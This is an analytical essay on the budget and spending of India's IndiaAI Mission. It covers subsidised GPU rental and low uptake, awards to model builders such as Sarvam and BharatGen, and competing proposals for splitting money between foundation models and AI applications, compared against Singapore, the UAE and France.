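India's government already pays for both building AI models and using them. The IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, subsidises Indian models and the computing to train them, and funds applications in farming, health care and education. The IT minister now talks mainly about applications, but most of the computing support has gone to teams building models. The Mission has spent only a small part of its budget, and many of the chips it offers are idle, so India could afford more of both for now. Deciding how to divide the next few billion rupees is harder, and most people who recommend doing both do not say how to do it.

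### Where the ₹103.7 billion goes

The Mission's budget is ₹103.7 billion (10,371.92 crore) over five years, according to MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a reply to parliament from the IT ministry. The Press Information Bureau (2024) rounded this down to "over Rs 10,300 crore". Outlook Business' *Explained* described a ₹200 billion Mission, but officials were still discussing whether to double the budget and had not settled the amount or timing.

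| Part of the Mission | Budget (₹ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 45.6 | 44% |
| Innovation Centre, which funds models | 19.7 | 19% |
| Finance for start-ups | 19.4 | 19% |
| Skills | 8.8 | 9% |
| Applications | 6.9 | 7% |
| Datasets | 2.0 | 2% |
| Overheads | 1.0 | 1% |
| Safety | 0.2 | 0.2% |

The table understates how far the Mission favours models. More than 85% of the Mission's computing subsidy has gone to generative models built in India, according to *India AI Mission* (2026), a budget analysis by Takshashila, a policy research centre in Bengaluru. If that share held, models would receive about ₹58 billion of the total, more than eight times as much as applications. But other parts of government pay for applications, including the farm service Bharat-VISTAAR.

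Most of this money has not been spent. The Mission spent ₹192 million in the 2024–25 financial year. The government budgeted ₹20 billion for the following year, cut that to ₹8 billion, and budgeted ₹10 billion for 2026–27. By 9 February 2026 the agency running the Mission had received about ₹4 billion, or 3.9% of the five-year total, according to a parliamentary reply summarised on the blog veda.ng. Even if the Mission spends everything in the latest estimates, it will have used less than a fifth of its budget by March 2027, three years after the cabinet approved it.

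Takshashila also writes that the government had paid out over ₹11 billion in computing subsidies, which is impossible if the agency had received only ₹4 billion in total. The larger figure probably refers to subsidies that officials had approved but not yet paid.

In July 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told parliament that 12 hackathons and innovation challenges had led to 62 prototypes and 20 working systems, the news agency ANI reported in *IndiaAI Mission: 20 Indigenous AI Models Selected* (2026). Twenty working systems is a modest result so far for a country that hopes to lead the world in applying AI. The count also doesn't measure benefit, since one good system could matter more than the other 19.

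### Renting chips at ₹65 an hour

The government says the Mission offers more than 38,000 GPUs, but most of them belong to private companies such as Yotta, Jio Platforms and Tata Communications. These companies bid an hourly price for each type of chip, and start-ups, researchers and public bodies apply for time. The government normally pays 40% of the bill and the user pays the rest. Teams training foundation models get a 100% subsidy, according to an unnamed source in Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*.

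The Press Information Bureau advertises ₹65 an hour, which Kashmir Life's *IndiaAI Mission* describes as an average and about a third of the global price. The lowest bids averaged ₹115 and were around ₹140 for an H100, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). A 40% discount brings these to ₹69 and ₹84. So ₹65 is roughly what an ordinary user pays on average across strong and weak chips. Training a large model requires the strong ones, which cost more.

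Most of these GPUs seem to be unused. veda.ng cites an Economic Times report that companies had committed 33,099 GPUs, the Mission had assigned 12,638, and users were running 7,418, or 22% of those committed. In October a senior official told Business Standard there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government was likely to encourage the companies to rent spare chips to customers worldwide, at higher commercial rates, until Indian demand picked up.

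Sarvam, meanwhile, wants five times as many advanced chips as it has. Both can be true because training a large model takes thousands of similar chips with fast connections between them. The Mission's GPUs are of several makes and spread across at least 14 companies, so many may be the wrong kind or in the wrong place. A start-up that would use only a few chips to run an application may also find 60% of the bill too much, or have too few customers to need them.

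The next bidding round moves more of the risk to taxpayers. It covers 10,000 new GPUs, and an official said the government would buy five years of time from the winners and then hand it out as people applied. If that means every hour, at the average price from earlier rounds, the cost would be:

10,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours × 5 years × ₹115 ≈ ₹50 billion

That is more than the Mission's entire computing budget. The government may intend to buy fewer hours or find more money, but if uptake stays low, it will take over the cost of idle chips from private companies.

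The official count of computing time is also hard to reconcile with Sarvam's reported allocation. Vaishnaw told parliament that the Mission had sanctioned about 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects. Sarvam's 4,096 chips, which it reportedly had for six months, would account for about 18 million on their own. The total may leave out the model builders, or somebody may have written 93 lakh (9.3 million) instead of 93 million. The second explanation is supported by the spending, since 93 million hours at ₹115 each would cost ₹10.7 billion, close to Takshashila's figure for the computing subsidy.

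### Sarvam, BharatGen and the other model builders

By February 2026 the Mission had chosen 12 organisations to build models: Sarvam, BharatGen, Soket AI, Gnani.ai, Gan AI, Avataar AI, Zenteiq, GenLoop, Intellihealth, Shodh AI, Fractal Analytics and Tech Mahindra's Makers Lab. By July it had identified 20 proposals for support, 12 for large models and eight for small ones. That is far more than the handful of national champions Raghavan asked for in June, although the money is concentrated in a few projects.

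Sarvam received ₹2.47 billion (247 crore) in support, according to PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026). This looks like the cost of renting 4,096 H100s for six months, because it works out at about ₹138 per chip per hour, almost exactly the going rate. If so, Sarvam received the use of chips and little or no cash.

It is less clear how much of the bill the government paid. Press reports cited by veda.ng put the subsidy at ₹987 million, or 40% of the bill, paid as debentures (loans that later turn into shares). Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* put the government's expected stake at 1–2% of the company. At Sarvam's June valuation of about ₹136 billion, ₹987 million would buy 0.7% and the whole bill would buy 1.8%. The reported stake therefore fits a full subsidy better, unless the debentures convert at a discount. Either way,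 taxpayers would share in any profit but have almost no say in whether Sarvam stopped training models or accepted a foreign buyer.

BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay, got four times as much. Its ₹9.89 billion (989 crore) equals half the Innovation Centre's five-year budget and is more than twice the cash the whole Mission had received by February. Entrepreneur India's *India Expands AI Mission with 12 LLM Builders* says the money is for models of up to a trillion parameters that handle text, speech and images. At ₹140 an hour, the money would buy about 70 million H100-hours. The final training run for a model that size might take five million, so BharatGen should have enough even after paying for staff, data and failed experiments.

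BharatGen has already released text, speech and document-reading models. Its newer Param2 supports 22 Indian languages, Kashmir Life reports, while Sarvam-105B officially supports ten. A Santali speaker might therefore get more from BharatGen, though Sarvam's February model showed that a model can support a language without answering well in it.

BharatGen may also be better than Sarvam at spreading skills. Its members include IITs in Madras, Kanpur and Mandi and information-technology institutes in Hyderabad and Delhi, according to *India’s Foundational Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Model Ambitions* (Palit and Kaur, 2026). Students who work on a model there can take what they learn to other employers, and the whole team would be harder for a foreign laboratory to hire away than Sarvam's small core group. But a consortium of universities can be slow to make decisions, and BharatGen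 is turning into a company.

Other awards were much smaller. Fractal received ₹346 million for a reasoning model of up to 70 billion parameters, intended for science, mathematics and medicine. BharatGen's award was about 28 times as large.

### What changed after the June order

Three days after the US order, Free Press Journal reported that the government had asked NITI Aayog to find the gaps in India's AI strategy. The government would use the findings either to widen the Mission or to start a new programme, according to Rakshit Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* (2026), which drew on The Economic Times. The Next Web reported that others had proposed a fund of $5 billion a year, more than four times the Mission's entire five-year budget.

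The announcements that followed were mostly about hardware. Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026) reports that the minister promised more computing power. Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026) reports that the cabinet approved ₹1.27 trillion for semiconductors a few days later. That is 12 times the IndiaAI Mission's budget. Palit and Kaur recall that an earlier attempt at chipmaking, the state-owned Semiconductor Complex founded in 1976, did not produce the results the government wanted.

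By August the government had also ordered an AI system capable of 1.1 exaflops, or 1.1 billion billion operations a second, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission: 20 Indigenous Models, 237 Projects Backed* (2026). About 1,100 H100s could match that speed in the usual number format for training, and Sarvam trained its February models on nearly four times as many.

The June order probably did not cause much of this, because a trillion-rupee chip programme takes more than a month to prepare and Vaishnaw had already outlined a second IndiaAI Mission in February. Vajiram & Ravi's *IndiaAI Mission 2.0* describes a move from building infrastructure towards research and wider use, especially by small businesses. The plan also includes Indian models, chip design and fair pay for people whose work trains AI. The cabinet does not seem to have approved a budget for the second mission by early December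 2026.

On 6 November Vaishnaw said India was focused on becoming "the application capital of the world", according to Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*. That is nearly Nilekani's slogan, but Vaishnaw also said the government was finalising plans for an Indian GPU, which goes further down the stack than Raghavan thought practical in March. Three weeks later the government launched Chariot-1, another set of Indian foundation models developed under the Mission, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Vaishnaw seems comfortable describing India's goal in Nilekani's terms while his ministry continues to fund much of what Raghavan wants.

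### Proposals between the two views

Takshashila's researchers hold the view closest to Nilekani's. In *Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get*, they argue that India cannot build the whole stack. They compare the Mission's roughly $1.2 billion over five years with the $91 billion that Alphabet, Google's owner, spent on capital projects in 2025. They want India to rely on open-source models, focus on use cases, and make everything the state pays for freely available, on the principle of "public money, public code".

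Their conclusion rests on the premise that a few companies will probably dominate the frontier, and they would count it a good outcome if those companies came from several countries. Nilekani rejects that premise and expects many competing suppliers. If a few companies do dominate, open models matter more, because India would have fewer alternatives when a supplier or its government refused access. It would also be riskier to assume that someone will keep publishing good open models.

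Their most useful suggestion concerns data. To help the cotton farmer with curling leaves, they would train a specialised model on photographs of local crop diseases and use a small language model only to translate between it and the farmer. Often nobody has collected the photographs, which holds such services back. They call large language models impractical for this work. That argument was more convincing before Sarvam cut its prices in November, though even a cheap large model would still need the photographs.

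The government's Economic Survey of January 2026 favoured smaller models for particular sectors over the pursuit of scale. Its view on cost is similar, but it would have Indians do more of the training. This approach spreads skill widely and survives the failure of any one project. But developers often make small models by adapting or imitating large ones, so India might still need large foreign models. General-purpose models may also overtake the specialised ones. A ministry that paid for separate crop, legal and medical models could find a few years later that one cheap general model did all three jobs better.

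Palit and Kaur, of the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore, suggest that India start with small and specialised models, build up computing, data and talent through public–private partnerships, and keep a large sovereign model as a long-term option. They are wary of India attempting too much too early because it spends only 0.6% of its GDP on research and development, compared with 2.4% in China. They also point out that many of India's best AI engineers work in the Indian offices of foreign companies, and suggest using incentives and research programmes to draw some of them into Indian projects.

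This is sensible, but the paper's closing recommendations include no budget and no test for moving to the next stage. A government could follow them and never train a large model, or declare the first stage complete and start training one immediately. India had already passed the first stage when the paper was published in March 2026, since Sarvam had released its 105-billion-parameter model and BharatGen had funding for one almost ten times as large.

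India could also bargain with the American technology companies investing there. Google plans to invest $15 billion in a data centre in Visakhapatnam, Amazon has pledged $35 billion across India by 2030 and Microsoft $17.5 billion. Together, these investments are more than 50 times the Mission's budget. The companies want land, electricity and favourable taxes, so Indian officials could ask for something in return, such as reserved computing time for Indian researchers or long notice before a service ends. But a contract with these companies could not override another American export order like June's, even if the machines were in Visakhapatnam.

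Drawing on Anirudh Suri's work for the Carnegie Endowment, Palit and Kaur also warn that India has concentrated on chips and infrastructure at the expense of data, talent and research. The Mission's idle GPUs are evidence for this. India will not gain much by bargaining for more data centres if it can't fill the ones it has.

In June, Suraj Amonkar of Fractal said India should pursue frontier research and also become a use-case capital. His company would benefit from both, since it sells AI to businesses and has ₹346 million (about $3.6 million) in public money for a reasoning model. That is a fraction of what Sarvam spent on models that were well behind the frontier, so frontier research would need a much larger budget.

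The table compares the proposals by cost, independence and skill.

| Proposal | Cost | Foreign dependency it removes | What India could do at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models and use cases (Takshashila) | Low; mostly data, hosting and purchasing | Hosted models, but not new open-weight releases | Run and adapt other people's models |
| Small models for each sector (Economic Survey) | Low for each model | Foreign suppliers of narrow tools | Train small models in many places |
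| Stages (Palit and Kaur) | Low at first, high later | Little at first | Train small models, and perhaps a large one later |
| Bargaining over data centres | Tax breaks, land and power | None, though it may buy notice | Run large data centres |
| Frontier research and use cases (Amonkar) | Highest | Hosted models and new releases, if the research succeeds | Train large models and apply them |

All five proposals would leave India importing chips. Only Amonkar's proposal and the later stages of Palit and Kaur's would let India replace a general-purpose model if foreign developers stopped publishing theirs. Takshashila's would probably help farmers most in the next few years, because it funds the missing data.

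### Singapore, the UAE and France

Other countries without American or Chinese budgets have also built language models, and Palit and Kaur draw on several of them.

Singapore took the cheapest route, continued pre-training. It made its Sea-Lion models by taking models that others had published and training them further on text in South-East Asian languages. By 2025 Sea-Lion covered 13 languages, including Javanese, Thai and Tamil, and the Indonesian technology group GoTo had adopted it.

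Adapting an existing model can cost far less than training one from scratch. If an Indian team took a model with as many active parameters as Sarvam-105B and trained it on another 500 billion tokens of Indian text, the usual rule of thumb suggests it would need about 22,000 H100-hours. That would cost ₹3 million at the Mission's price, against roughly ₹73 million for Sarvam's 12 trillion tokens. The team would learn less, and would depend on the original developer for the next version. The models Sarvam trained from scratch beat its earlier adaptation, Sarvam-M, but they were also newer, so this is only weak evidence that starting from scratch works better.

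The United Arab Emirates set up an investment vehicle called MGX to mobilise $100 billion in assets, more than 80 times the IndiaAI Mission's budget, though only some of the money could go to models. A state-backed institute developed the Falcon family of open-source models, which businesses can run without the most powerful GPUs. But the country has little independence in the layers below the models because it has tied itself closely to American companies. Microsoft put $1.5 billion into the UAE's national AI champion, G42, and MGX works with both Microsoft and OpenAI.

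France relied mainly on private companies to build its models, with state support. Its best-known developer, Mistral, is the closest of these examples to what Raghavan wants Sarvam to become. In April, Mistral Small 4 scored well above Sarvam-105B on Artificial Analysis's index, but less than half as high as the leaders. Mistral is still a useful second supplier for Indian customers, so a country can help others without having the best model. But the best open-weight models still come from China, not from any of these three countries.

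India does not closely resemble the UAE, Singapore or France. It has many more people to serve than the UAE and less money for each of them. Singapore's method would suit India well for languages such as Santali, which have little text and few customers. France's experience supports giving a good private team time, but it does not show how many such teams India should pay for. Sarvam and BharatGen, two teams the Mission has supported, are now aiming to build models with a trillion parameters. Each could be a backup for the other, and together they will train more engineers than either would alone, but they will also compete for the same small group of experienced people.

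### Dividing the money

The advice to "do both" is easy to agree with because it leaves open whether research or applications would get less. Amonkar did not propose a split between the two, and neither did Aravind Srinivas of Perplexity when he gave India the same advice in 2025.

Digital Green says its farm assistant costs ₹33 per farmer per year. At that rate, BharatGen's ₹9.89 billion award would provide one to all 140 million Indian farmers for just over two years. A minister might still prefer to fund the model, because it could leave India with trained engineers and something to build on long after that. She might prefer the farm advice if it were shown to raise incomes, but no one has shown this. A trial to find out would cost very little compared with either option.

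For now India can pay for both, because the Mission has so much unspent money and so many idle chips. Skilled people are scarcer. An engineer who spends a year training a trillion-parameter model can't spend that year on speech recognition for Telugu farmers, and the Mission has been slow to produce more engineers. In 2024 MeitY said it was awarding fellowships to 900 undergraduate and master's students a year, plus others to doctoral students. By July 2026 it had awarded 686 in all, according to Vaishnaw's reply to parliament.
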